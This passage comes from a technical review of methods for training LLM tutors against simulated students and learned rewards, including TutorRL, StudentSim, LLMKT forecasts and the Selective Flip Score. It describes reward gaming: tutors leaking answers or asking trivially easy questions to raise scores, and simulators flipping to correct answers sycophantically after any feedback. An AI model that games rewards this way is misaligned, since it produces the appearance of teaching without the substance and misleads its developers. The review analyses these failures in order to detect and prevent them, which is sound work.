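| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 66.7% | 56.7% | 6.6% | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned with DPO | 68.4% | 57.6% | 5.3% | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1, oracle | 51.0% | 67.6% | 18.7% | 0.21 |

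Fine-tuning helped with almost everything except correctness. The prompted models score slightly higher on correctness, mostly because both they and the students usually answer correctly. The simple prompt is nearly the same as the one Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues wrote for TutorRL's student, though TutorRL didn't use it with GPT-4.1.

A tutor that has to diagnose mistakes needs simulated students that make realistic ones, but every simulator did badly at this. Without the summary, the best one reproduced the student's error about 8% of the time. DPO didn't help, probably because the fine-tuned model rarely produced the right error, which left few good examples to use as preferred responses.

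Three people who had taught or tutored mathematics checked 190 of the turns, with similar results. They found the same error in 6% of cases for the DPO model and 24% for the oracle.

These percentages are better than they look, because nobody could predict a student's next message exactly. Scarlatos and colleagues don't know what the best possible score would be. Training a tutor may not require exact prediction if the simulated students, as a group, behave like real ones.

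Simulated students don't yet respond to tutors the way real students do. The prompted models gave correct answers and asked for information too often, and they too rarely went off topic or simply acknowledged the tutor. When one tutor invited a student to enter an answer, the student wrote "yes", while GPT-5 mini wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." Real students averaged about four words per message. GPT-4.1 averaged eleven, even when given a real dialogue as an example, and the DPO model averaged two.

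The simulated students also wrote too much alike, whereas some real students were chatty, some terse and some consistently helpless. A tutor trained on the simulated students would get little practice in adapting to different people.

### Correcting the answer whatever the tutor says

A simulated student could make the intended mistake but abandon it for the wrong reason. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested this by varying the tutor's feedback while keeping the student's mistake fixed.

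The student who turned 3(x + 4) into 3x + 4 could receive any of the three types of feedback. *Targeted* feedback addresses the actual misconception: "What does the 3 in front of the bracket multiply?" *Misaligned* feedback addresses a different but plausible one: "Be careful with the sign when you move a term across." *Generic* feedback is just "That's not right. Try again."

A student who really believes that the 3 multiplies only the x should usually need the targeted feedback. Let $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ be the rates at which the simulator switches to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. The *Selective Flip Score* is

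$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

A simulator that corrects itself only after targeted feedback scores 1. One that corrects itself equally often after anything scores 0.

Do and colleagues tested seven models of 4 to 120 billion parameters on arithmetic problems and on real multiple-choice questions from Eedi, and all scored close to zero. On the arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B switched to the right answer 96% of the time after targeted feedback, 94% after misaligned feedback and 93% after generic feedback. A tutor trained against this student would earn almost no extra reward for working out what the student had misunderstood, since generic feedback such as "Try again" works nearly as well.

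The models were apparently solving the problem again from their own knowledge. Models that got the answer more often after generic feedback tended to have a lower SFS. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, had rates of 73%, 68% and 59%, for an SFS of 0.09. A weaker model is therefore a slightly better student by this measure, but mostly because detailed feedback helps it more than vague feedback does. Llama-3.1-8B still barely distinguished the right diagnosis from the wrong one.

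The prompts gave the models a wrong answer but did not name the misconception, and this omission does not seem to fully explain the result. When Do and colleagues first asked the models to explain the wrong answer, several of the stronger ones gave reasoning that fitted the misconception well, but they still abandoned it after any feedback. Telling the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference.

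A more serious limitation is that no real students took the test. Some wrong answers are slips, and a student who slipped may well find the mistake after hearing only "Try again". The right SFS for a simulator is therefore probably below 1. Nobody has measured how far below, but a value as low as 0.02 seems implausible.

Training can change this behaviour. GPT-4o-mini wrote examples in which the student corrects the answer after targeted feedback but otherwise keeps it, argues or gets confused. In one illustration, a student calculates 82 − 25 as 63 and asks why they can't take the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Fine-tuning on such examples raised Qwen3-4B's SFS by 0.56 on the arithmetic problems and 0.25 on the Eedi questions. Llama-3.1-8B's SFS rose by 0.45 and 0.09, respectively.

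The researchers then applied GRPO with a reward built from the same score. After targeted feedback, the simulator earns +1 for switching to the correct answer and −1 for not switching. After the other two types, it earns −0.5 for switching and +0.5 for not switching. If the three types are equally common, the average reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2F_T - 1) + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - F_M\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - F_G\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\text{SFS}$$

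so raising the reward raises the SFS. GRPO improved on fine-tuning more consistently than DPO did. Simulators trained on one set of problems also did much better than untrained ones on the other set, so they hadn't just memorised particular misconceptions. Whether they hold anything like a belief is another matter, because the score measures only when they change their answers.

### StudentSim

In StudentSim, Yang and colleagues tried to build simulators of particular students in chess, English writing and mathematics. They scored each simulator on *fidelity*, which is how well its responses match the student's own, and *responsiveness*, which is how often it reaches the correct response after reading a tutor's guidance.

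Training has two stages, because one student's records are too few to train a model on their own. The first stage pools records from many students in a subject and trains one shared simulator on them. For chess, the pool was 100,000 records from 100 players on the website Lichess. The second stage trains the shared simulator a little more on one student's records, which number 1,000 for a chess player, 153 for a mathematics student and 73 for a learner of English. This produces 60 simulators, all based on Qwen3-4B.

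In both stages, a fifth of the records include guidance. These contain a problem, the student's wrong response, a tutor's message and the correct response. The other records contain only a problem and what the student did. The researchers trained on each student's earlier records and tested on later ones.

| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
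|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

In chess, fidelity is the share of positions in which the simulator picks the move the player made. GPT-5.4's score of 0.23 is a weak baseline for StudentSim, because only StudentSim's prompt included five likely moves from Maia2, a specialised predictor of human chess moves. Maia2 alone scored 0.45, so it is the better baseline for StudentSim's 0.51. The smaller gain is still useful. Maia2 uses only the position and the player's rating, so in a given position it predicts the same move for any two players with the same rating.

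The mathematics result is less convincing. The simulator had to predict which of four options the student chose, and 70.6% of the students' answers were correct. Always picking the correct answer would therefore score 0.71, above both StudentSim and GPT-5.4, without reproducing any mistakes. A separate score for the 29.4% of answers that were wrong would show much more clearly whether StudentSim had learned to predict students' mistakes.

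Pooling records helped. When the researchers replaced the shared chess records with one player's records repeated 100 times, fidelity fell from 0.51 to 0.46 and responsiveness from 0.90 to 0.83, averaged over three players. They report no similar test that removes the second stage, so its contribution is uncertain. In mathematics, that stage makes only three updates to the weights, which can't have taught the model much about an individual.

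### What responsiveness leaves out

StudentSim's responsiveness doesn't measure how real students respond to guidance. The Lichess and mathematics records contain no tutoring, so other language models, given the correct response, wrote the guidance afterwards, and no student read it. Real teachers wrote the English corrections, but the target is the teacher's correction, not what the learner wrote next. In every record with guidance, the final response is correct, so the simulator's training data has no examples of a student who is still wrong after receiving guidance.

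Yang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a reward for tutors should show whether guidance moved the student towards the response it was meant to produce, and that collecting real replies to every kind of guidance would be very expensive. Their argument is reasonable, but the choice makes responsiveness equivalent to Do and colleagues' $F_T$ without the other two rates. A student who corrects the answer after any feedback would get a perfect score. GPT-5.4 may even have lost points for acting well, if it sometimes stayed wrong because it was playing a confused student.

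The chess simulator seems to use the words of the guidance. When trained on no records with guidance, it found the best move only 17% of the time, even though it was given guidance during the test. Including guidance in 2.5% of the training records raised this to 83%. A 4-billion-parameter model also plays chess poorly, so it can't easily find the best move without guidance.

Both simulators also responded better to direct correction than to questions. StudentSim found the best chess move 99.6% of the time when the tutor explained the error and stated the correction, but 76.5% when the tutor only asked questions. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 96.5% and 51.7%. Weaker responses to questions are realistic, but a tutor rewarded only for the student's next move would learn from either simulator to tell the student the move.

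### Training chess tutors against the simulators

The researchers then used StudentSim to train a chess tutor. In each round, the tutor saw a position and a real player's bad move and wrote some guidance. The simulator read it and chose a new move, and the chess engine Stockfish measured the improvement in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The basic reward was

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{improvement}}{500}\right)$$

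with the improvement limited to 1,500 either way. An improvement worth one pawn earns about 0.20 and one worth five pawns about 0.76, so a single huge blunder can't dominate training.

The experiment compared three tutors, all starting from the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. The first had no reinforcement learning, the second was trained by reinforcement learning with GPT-5.4 playing the student, and the third was trained the same way with StudentSim. This version of StudentSim was the shared first-stage simulator, so the experiment did not test whether simulating individual students improves a tutor.

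Eight competitive chess players rated the tutors' guidance without knowing which tutor wrote it, producing 74 sets of ratings on 30 positions. Accuracy is the share of replies without a seriously misleading error, and the other ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Tutor | Accuracy | Guidance quality | Personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
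| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor looks much better, but its reward had two additions that the GPT-5.4 version lacked. One multiplied the basic reward by a number that fell from 1 to about 0.14 as the guidance became less Socratic, or less reliant on questions. The other lowered the reward when the guidance misdescribed the board, for example by placing a piece on the wrong square. The raters judged personalisation for a student who prefers Socratic teaching, and accuracy partly by whether the guidance described the board correctly. The two largest gains, in personalisation and accuracy, are therefore in qualities that the additions rewarded directly.

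Yang and colleagues count these two reward terms in StudentSim's favour because both are small classifiers that read the simulator's internal activations, which GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. But the style classifier learned to copy a word-frequency classifier that works on any text, and some of the labels for board errors came from a rule-based chess program. The researchers could therefore have added similar terms to the GPT-5.4 reward. Until someone does, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the better student.

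Guidance quality is the fairest of the three comparisons because neither extra term targets it as directly as the other two. The StudentSim tutor leads the GPT-5.4 version by 0.23 points, and by 0.20 among the three strongest players. The difference is encouraging, but it is small and based on few ratings, and no one tested whether taking lessons from these tutors improves a person's chess.

### How to validate a simulator

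A developer could test a simulator in the following order, starting with the cheapest checks.

1. Predict each student's later answers from earlier ones, and compare the result with crude rules such as "always answer correctly". Score the student's wrong answers separately. Run the test more than once, too. The same StudentSim model scored 0.57 and then 0.95 for responsiveness on the same 315 mathematics records. Yang and colleagues attribute this to rounding in the model's arithmetic and report stable scores on the full 879 records, but random rounding effects should mostly cancel out over 315.
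2. Compare simulated and real students as groups. They should be right about equally often, write messages of similar length and differ from one another to a similar degree.
3. Give the same simulated student targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, and also the plain answer. Then assign the same kinds of feedback at random to real students who made the same mistake. The simulator mainly has to reproduce the *differences* between them. In GRPO, a simulator that is equally overoptimistic about every conversation does little harm, because subtracting the group's mean removes the excess. One that responds to "Try again" as well as to a good question removes the signal that the tutor needs.
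4. Try to cheat. Pair the simulator with tutors that announce the answer, repeat one phrase or give confident but false hints. If they earn about as much as a good tutor, a trained tutor will probably discover the same tricks.
5. Repeat these checks after training the tutor, because its messages may no longer resemble the ones in the earlier tests. Scarlatos and colleagues give a similar warning about simulators trained on scores from language models, and recommend that human experts evaluate the results.

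Many training setups also use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the tutor's replies against written criteria. Yang and colleagues point out that the judge is typically the same general-purpose model that plays the student. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that a reply was good. If the model overrates polished explanations, it will act as though it understood them when playing the student and score them highly when judging.

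Suppose that, among hints that wouldn't help a real student, the simulator improves after 20% and the judge approves 20%. If their errors are independent, only 4% of these hints pass both checks. If they make the same errors, 20% pass, and the judge adds no protection. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it trains the tutor to give more of the bad hints that pass.

A model that checks its own output may catch few of its mistakes. In Do and colleagues' training data, GPT-4o-mini both wrote and checked the example replies, and it rejected only 0.2% of those for the arithmetic problems. The replies may have been excellent, or the model may have missed its own errors. The SFS avoids this problem because it depends on whether the final answer is correct, not on the judge's opinion.

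To test for shared errors, a developer can take hints that real students have received and record which ones helped. The simulator and the judge then evaluate the same hints, and the developer counts how often both wrongly accept a bad one. If this happens much more often than it would if their errors were independent, they share a bias. A judge from another company may reduce the overlap, but it may also have learned from similar text, so the developer should repeat the count after switching. Exact checks such as an answer key or Stockfish are safer where they exist, but they can only assess the answer that the simulated student gives. Developers still need real students to find out whether a student would have given that answer after the same hint.

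## Rewarding single replies by what the student does next

Petukhova and colleagues made their preference pairs by making good replies worse, so nothing a student did could affect the training. Training can take the student into account by forecasting, for each possible reply, whether the student's next answer will be right. A knowledge-tracing model that reads dialogue can make this forecast without simulating the rest of the conversation.

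Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor on such forecasts in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*. They started from Llama 3.1 8B and the MathDial conversations.

### Scoring four candidate replies

For each teacher turn, the researchers collected four candidate replies:

- the reply that the human teacher wrote
- one from GPT-4o, whose prompt contained the grading criteria and asked for a reply that would lead to a correct response
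- one from Llama 3.1 8B, with a generic prompt to act as a maths tutor
- one from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B with the same prompt, mainly as a source of bad examples

LLMKT, a knowledge-tracing model built on a language model, then read the conversation and each candidate. It estimated the student's mastery of each skill that the tutor's task required and combined these estimates into $y$, the probability that the student's next turn would be correct.

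GPT-4o graded the same candidates. It judged whether each reply was accurate, moved the student forward, identified the mistake, gave a hint, withheld the final answer and encouraged the student. It also gave an overall mark from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1 and called $r$. The combined score is

$$s = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\, r$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the forecast and the rubric and is normally 0.5. Two candidates for the same turn formed a preference pair if their scores differed by more than 0.1. The researchers discarded closer pairs as too noisy.

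Take the student who reached x = 14/3, with numbers invented for illustration. Reply A is "Put 14/3 back into the original equation. What does the left side come to?" Its forecast is 0.50, because the student has to work with a fraction, and its rubric score is 0.90. Reply B is "What is 3 × 4?", with a forecast of 0.95 and a rubric score of 0.70. Then

$$s_A = 0.5(0.50) + 0.5(0.90) = 0.70, \qquad s_B = 0.5(0.95) + 0.5(0.70) = 0.825$$

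The difference is 0.125, so the tutor learns to prefer "What is 3 × 4?" With $\lambda = 0.25$, the scores are 0.80 and 0.76, which are too close to form a pair. With $\lambda = 0$, only the rubric counts, and A wins by 0.20.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,080 of GPT-4o's replies, a method called distillation, because the original model did poorly on the rubric. They then applied DPO with 9,662 preference pairs. Four candidates can form six pairs, so roughly half of the possible pairs cleared the threshold. They set DPO's $\beta$ to 0.1 instead of the common 0.5 because the model had to move further from its starting point before LLMKT's forecasts rose.

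### What the training changed

The researchers compared the tutors on 3,101 turns from held-out conversations.

| Tutor | Forecast of a correct next turn | Rubric score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human teachers | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with the criteria | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted with the criteria | 0.43 | 7.20 |
| Llama fine-tuned on human teachers' replies | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| Llama fine-tuned on GPT-4o's replies | 0.47 | 8.93 |
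| The same model after DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

Most of the improvement on the rubric came from distillation, and most of the improvement in the forecast came from DPO. Prompting GPT-4o to aim for a correct response changed the forecast much less than training did.

The human teachers' low rubric score is weaker evidence of poor teaching than it seems, because they had never seen the rubric, whereas GPT-4o had it in its prompt and also did the grading. Still, many of the teachers' replies were short requests to try again, and a few teachers got frustrated with the student. Llama learned to write similar short replies but made more factual errors, so it scored even lower.

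Scarlatos and colleagues also varied $\lambda$, the weight on the forecast, from 0 to 1 on 500 turns. Increasing it generally raised predicted correctness and lowered the rubric score. However, raising $\lambda$ from 0.75 to 1 did not improve predicted correctness further, and lowering it from 0.25 to 0 reduced the rubric score. They suggest that a little of each signal may help with the other goal, though differences on 500 turns could also be noise.

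The trained tutor's main strategy was to set small, concrete tasks. It also asked questions more often than the other tutors, which tended to tell the student what to do. The rubric didn't include these strategies, so they probably came from LLMKT's forecasts.

In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half-dozen. The student works out that a dozen sells for $60 and calls this the profit. The tutors replied as follows:

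- The human teacher pointed out that the strawberries had cost Chloe money and said, "Try again." LLMKT gave the student a 33% chance of a correct next turn, and GPT-4o gave the reply 4 out of 10.
- GPT-4o calculated the cost and profit for a half-dozen and asked the student to redo the total. The forecast was 59%, and the mark was 10.
- The DPO tutor asked, "If $50 is for 12, how much is $50 divided by 2?" The forecast was 84%, and the mark was again 10.

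Only the human teacher tells the student why $60 is not the profit. GPT-4o's reply got full marks although it gave away half the solution. The DPO tutor's question usefully leads towards the cost of a half-dozen, but a student can answer "25" and still believe that profit means money received.

### The easier question

A reply can raise the chance of a correct next turn by teaching the student something or by asking for something easier. The forecast $y$ doesn't distinguish between these. In the earlier knowledge-tracing example, the student had a 48% chance of answering correctly. Suppose that question was about brackets, and the tutor asks for 3 × 4 instead. If the student has a 95% chance of having mastered multiplication, the same slip and guess rates give

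$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.865$$

The reward has nearly doubled, and the student has learned nothing about brackets.

A reward for answerable questions has some use, because breaking a problem into manageable steps is a normal part of scaffolding. A student who has been told "Try again" for the third time probably needs an easier question. But the reward favours easier questions at every turn, even when the student is ready for a harder one, so it discourages the tutor from fading its support. The rubric only partly prevents this. It checks that the tutor withholds the final answer, but a tutor can do that and still reduce the problem to a string of trivial sums.

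One remedy is to keep the question fixed. Yang and colleagues do this by comparing two chess moves in the same position. The tutor then can't raise its reward by switching to an easier question, but it can still do so by telling the student the best move. Any reward based on the student's next turn has to address both shortcuts.

### Training on the yardstick

The rise from 0.49 to 0.65 is LLMKT's own estimate, and LLMKT also helped choose the replies that the tutor trained on. The increase therefore shows that training raised the score it was designed to raise. The researchers would have needed real students, or at least a separately trained predictor, to show that students would answer correctly more often. They acknowledge the lack of real students as the study's most significant limitation. MathDial's students are simulated too, so LLMKT's records of success and failure don't come from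 children.

LLMKT has an AUC of 0.76 on MathDial. Given one turn where the student was right and one where the student was wrong, it assigns the first a higher probability of a correct answer 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the two turns usually come from different conversations, while training the tutor requires comparing replies to the same student at the same moment. LLMKT could get a high AUC by giving lower probabilities to hard questions and struggling students, even if it can't predict which of two hints is better.

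Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues*, tried to predict student success on the next turn in MathDial without showing the model the tutor's next reply. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model reached 64% accuracy, against 52 to 54% for simple methods that used only the types of earlier tutor moves. However, its F1 score was slightly lower, which suggests that it mostly predicted the more common outcome. The tutor's reply may therefore supply much of the information behind LLMKT's forecasts, although the studies used different measures. That information could be about how well the reply teaches, or just about how hard its question is.

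Records of past tutoring also make it hard to tell what caused a student to succeed or fail. Ikram and colleagues found that in MathDial, conversations with more telling were less likely to succeed. But the teachers did more telling when students were already stuck, so the telling may not have caused the failures. A predictor trained on these records can learn the same association and give a reply a lower score because teachers tend to use it with struggling students.

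Scarlatos and colleagues also asked two university student volunteers to judge 50 turns from ten conversations. The students didn't know where each reply came from. They ranked three replies by how likely each was to get a correct response (1 was best) and marked them on the rubric.

| Tutor | Average rank | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Human teachers | 2.12 | 7.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.13 | 8.07 |
| DPO tutor | 1.75 | 8.55 |

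The DPO tutor's lead was statistically significant on both measures, but the volunteers barely agreed with each other. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.06, meaning they agreed on the order of two replies about 53% of the time. Their agreement with LLMKT was 0.08, and the correlation between their rubric marks was 0.15. The significance tests probably also overstate the evidence, because five consecutive turns from one conversation are not independent.

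Even perfect agreement between the volunteers and LLMKT would not have settled the main question, because both were predicting the same thing, and a trivial question should rank high by that measure.

### Looking more than one turn ahead

Some useful replies make the next answer more likely to be wrong. A tutor might ask the algebra student to write 3(x + 4) without brackets. The student will probably write 3x + 4 again, and the tutor will have learned where the problem is. A reward based on the next turn penalises this question, even though the question could make the rest of the conversation much better.

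To give such a question credit, a developer can score each candidate reply as *CollabLLM* does, by averaging over simulated continuations of the conversation. If $c_1, \dots, c_K$ are the $K$ continuations and $R$ scores how each turns out, the estimated value of reply $u$ is

$$V(u) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(c_k)$$

*Beyond Pedagogical Principles* (Xin Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds preferences for a Socratic tutor partly from such continuations. Adak and colleagues write that the method still aims for a successful conversation but estimates how much each reply contributes to it. The resulting preferences are still between single replies, so DPO can use them.

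These estimates are noisy and take a lot of computation. If the student succeeds in half of all continuations, an estimate from eight of them has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, and the difference between two replies has a standard error of 25 points. Reducing the error of the difference to 5 points would take about 200 continuations per reply. Even with eight continuations each, four candidates at each of 3,080 turns would require nearly 100,000 continuations, while LLMKT would require only 12,320 forecasts. Adak and colleagues see a general trade-off in which frequent rewards are easy to learn from but also easy to game, while later outcomes reflect learning more directly but are noisier and depend more on the simulator.

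Another approach is to have the policy choose from a short list of actions, as researchers did before language models. In *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor* (Nam, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025), the policy chooses at each turn whether to instruct, encourage, refocus the student or ask a question, and a language model writes the reply. The policy's input is a list of 25 features, such as whether the student asked a question or expressed positive sentiment, rather than the conversation itself. Claude 3 Sonnet extracts most of these features from the dialogue.

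The policy was trained on 3,000 synthetic conversations about one average-speed problem. The reward is +1 if the student solves the problem within 20 turns and −1 otherwise, and it is multiplied by a discount $\gamma$ below 1 for each turn of delay. The policy can therefore learn that a question helps the student several turns later. Training does not require a GPU, and a developer can see which action the policy chose.

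Nam and colleagues report that the policy helped simulated students solve the problem substantially more often than prompting did. But Claude 3 Sonnet both wrote the training conversations and played the student in the tests, so the policy may have adapted to that model's behavior. The reward also has no penalty for giving away the answer. With $\gamma = 0.9$, solving the problem at turn 3 earns 0.73 and solving it at turn 10 earns 0.35, so a tutor that gives the solution early could score well.

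*Sherpa* (2026) instead rewards the tutor for how much the student improves over its performance without tutoring, and assigns credit by comparing different conversations at the same turn. This is close to rewarding the whole conversation.

### When the student is another model

Some developers want a teacher whose students really are language models. Companies often train a small model on worked reasoning from a larger one, and the quality of that reasoning affects how much the small model learns. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) at the Japanese company Sakana AI trained a model to write better explanations for this purpose.

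Their teacher receives both the problem and the correct solution, so it only has to explain how one leads to the other. A student model then reads the problem and the explanation, and the reward depends on how probable the student model finds the correct solution. For a problem $q$, an explanation $t$ and a solution $z$, this part of the reward is

$$r^{\text{SS}} = \text{avg}\{\log \pi_s(z \mid t, q)\} + 0.01 \min\{\log \pi_s(z \mid t, q)\}$$

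where $\pi_s$ is the student model and the average and minimum run over the tokens of the solution. The student doesn't have to produce a correct solution before the teacher gets a useful score, since one explanation can make the solution slightly more probable than another.

By itself, this reward would favour an explanation that just repeated the solution. Cetin and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for steps that the student wouldn't expect. At each token of the explanation, they compare the teacher's probabilities, which take the solution into account, with the student's, which depend only on the problem and the explanation so far. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The full reward is

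$$r = r^{\text{SS}} - 3\, r^{\text{KL}}$$

where $r^{\text{KL}}$ is the average divergence plus 0.01 times the largest one.

Suppose, to simplify, that only two tokens can come next and the teacher gives one of them a 90% probability. If this token begins a sudden statement of the answer, the student might give it 1%, making the divergence about 3.8. If it begins a natural next step, the student might give it 50%, making the divergence about 0.37. An explanation made of natural steps therefore gets a much smaller penalty.

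The teacher had 7 billion parameters and trained on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. The researchers then fine-tuned new students on its explanations and tested them on other problems. A 7-billion-parameter student's average score across three benchmarks rose from 39.2% to 49.5%. The same student reached 46.6% when it trained on edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 73.2% with the teacher's explanations and 71.5% with the edited DeepSeek-R1 reasoning. These leads are modest, and on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, each is a single problem.

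The test of the reward is more impressive. The researchers generated 16 explanations for every problem, sorted them into 16 datasets by reward rank, and trained a separate student on each. The datasets' ranks correlated with the students' later performance at above 0.89. LLMKT's forecasts have no comparable check, because nobody has shown that the replies it scores highly make students better at solving problems.

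Much of the method depends on the student being a model. A model learns from an explanation by adjusting its weights to make each token more probable, so it is supposed to imitate complete solutions, whereas a tutor should keep a person from copying them. The student model also trains on thousands of explanations, some of them thousands of tokens long, without getting bored or asking a question. The teacher never has to work out what a particular student has misunderstood.

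The penalty for unexpected steps could still be useful in tutoring, since a hint is poor if it makes sense only to someone who knows the answer. Applying it would require a simulated student whose probabilities match what a real learner finds obvious. Cetin and colleagues could read these probabilities directly from the student model and test 64 explanations of the same problem on identical copies of it. A real student gives only an answer and can't forget one explanation before hearing the next.

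## Rewarding a whole conversation by the student's later success

Scoring a single reply requires either a forecast of what the student will do or many simulated continuations. A developer can avoid both by letting the tutor finish the conversation and then testing the student. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used this approach in TutorRL.

### One round of TutorRL

The tutor starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a frozen copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct plays the student. The problems come from BigMath, a large mathematics dataset. The researchers kept problems with a single numerical answer that the student solves alone between 1% and 60% of the time, using 10,000 for training and 500 for testing. On average, the student solves about 25% of these problems and the tutor 66%. The tutor doesn't see the correct answer, so it sometimes has to teach a problem it can't solve.

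For each problem, training goes through these steps:

1. The tutor holds eight separate conversations with the student, each up to 16 turns long. For about half of the problems the student opens with an attempted solution, and for the rest the tutor speaks first. The tutor can end a conversation early.
2. After each conversation, the student writes eight full solutions to the same problem with the whole conversation still in view. The share with the right answer is $r_{\text{sol}}$.
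3. A judge model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reads the conversation four times, twice to look for answer leakage and twice to assess helpfulness. If it accepts the conversation all four times, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. A formula turns $r_{\text{sol}}$ and $r_{\text{ped}}$ into one reward for the conversation.
5. GRPO compares the eight rewards and updates the tutor on its own turns only.

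Training doesn't require people to write or rate tutoring dialogues. One run makes about 300 updates and covers about a fifth of the problems. It takes two days on four A100 GPUs and costs about $400.

For the helpfulness check, the judge is instructed to assess whether the tutor's messages are short, natural and entirely in English, and whether the student does most of the talking, but not whether the tutor found the student's mistake. The judge isn't given the correct answer in either check, so $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the only part of the reward that depends on the mathematics.

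### What telling costs

The reward for a conversation is

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty that the developer chooses. If the judge accepts the conversation, the second term is zero and the tutor earns the student's success rate. If the judge rejects it, the tutor loses $\lambda$.

Suppose the tutor states the solution in one conversation, and the student then gets six of the eight re-test answers right. The judge rejects the conversation, so its reward is $0.75 - \lambda$. In another conversation, the tutor only asks questions, the student gets three of the eight answers right, and the judge accepts the conversation, so its reward is 0.375. Stating the solution gets a higher reward when $\lambda$ is below 0.375.

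That threshold changes from problem to problem. If telling brings the student to 100% and questions bring it to 25%, $\lambda$ has to exceed 0.75. Because $r_{\text{sol}}$ can't exceed 1, any $\lambda$ above 1 ranks every accepted conversation above every rejected one (ignoring small rewards for correct formatting and ending early).

Raising $\lambda$ beyond 1 still affects training because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. Suppose the judge accepts four conversations, two with a success rate of 0.25 and two with 0.5, and rejects four with 0.75. The advantages of the better and worse accepted conversations differ by 0.77 with $\lambda = 1$, but by 0.44 with $\lambda = 1.5$, because the larger penalty increases the standard deviation. The tutor then learns more about avoiding rejection and less about which accepted conversations helped the student more.

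The researchers also tried a "hard" version, in which a rejected conversation earns $-\lambda$ however well the student does afterwards, so the tutor gets no credit for success that comes from telling the student the answer.

### The trade-off in the results

For the test, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues switched the judge to Gemma3-27B, a model from another company, but kept the instructions for detecting leakage. The student's learning gain on the tutored problem is the rise in its solve rate.

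| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Fine-tuned on accepted conversations | 8.9 | 36.0% |
| Multi-turn DPO | 16.4 | 35.6% |
| TutorRL, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| TutorRL, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| TutorRL, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
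| TutorRL, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| TutorRL, hard version, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With no penalty, the tutor nearly always gives the solution away. The student's success rate rises from about 25% to about 61%, close to the tutor's own 66% and roughly what copying the tutor's solutions would produce.

A penalty of 0.5 removes most of the leakage and reduces the rise by only about 5 points. This is the most encouraging result in the table because the student can do nearly as well without the tutor obviously giving away the answer. At $\lambda = 0.75$, the tutor produces more than twice the rise of its starting model and about a third of the leakage.

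The trade-off is only loosely controllable, though Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe it as controllable. Leakage rose from 10.6% to 18.4% between 0.75 and 1.0, when it should have fallen. That difference is too large to come from chance in 500 test conversations, so training runs probably vary a lot. A developer who wants a particular leakage rate would have to train several models and measure each one.

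The judge can't replace the reward for student success. When the researchers removed $r_{\text{sol}}$ from the hard version, leakage fell to 3.4%, but the student gained only 7.6 points, less than with the original model.

LearnLM 2.0 Flash almost never leaked, and its student barely improved. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it may withhold too much help. They may be right, but the test favours TutorRL, which trained with the same student and against the same leakage instructions. The simulated student is also a small model, which may gain little from an open question that would help a person. On Ped-RM, a separate learned scorer of teaching quality, LearnLM 2.0 Flash scored 6.8 and the $\lambda = 1.5$ tutor 4.4, so the claim that the 7-billion-parameter tutor matches LearnLM holds on only some measures.

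The comparison with fine-tuning and DPO tests the training method better because all three tutors start from the same model. The researchers had the original model hold eight conversations on each of about 3,000 problems. They fine-tuned one tutor on roughly 14,000 accepted conversations and trained another on 36,000 pairs of better and worse conversations with a multi-turn version of DPO. Both tutors leaked slightly more than the original model. TutorRL learned from a similar number of conversations, but kept producing new ones as it trained.

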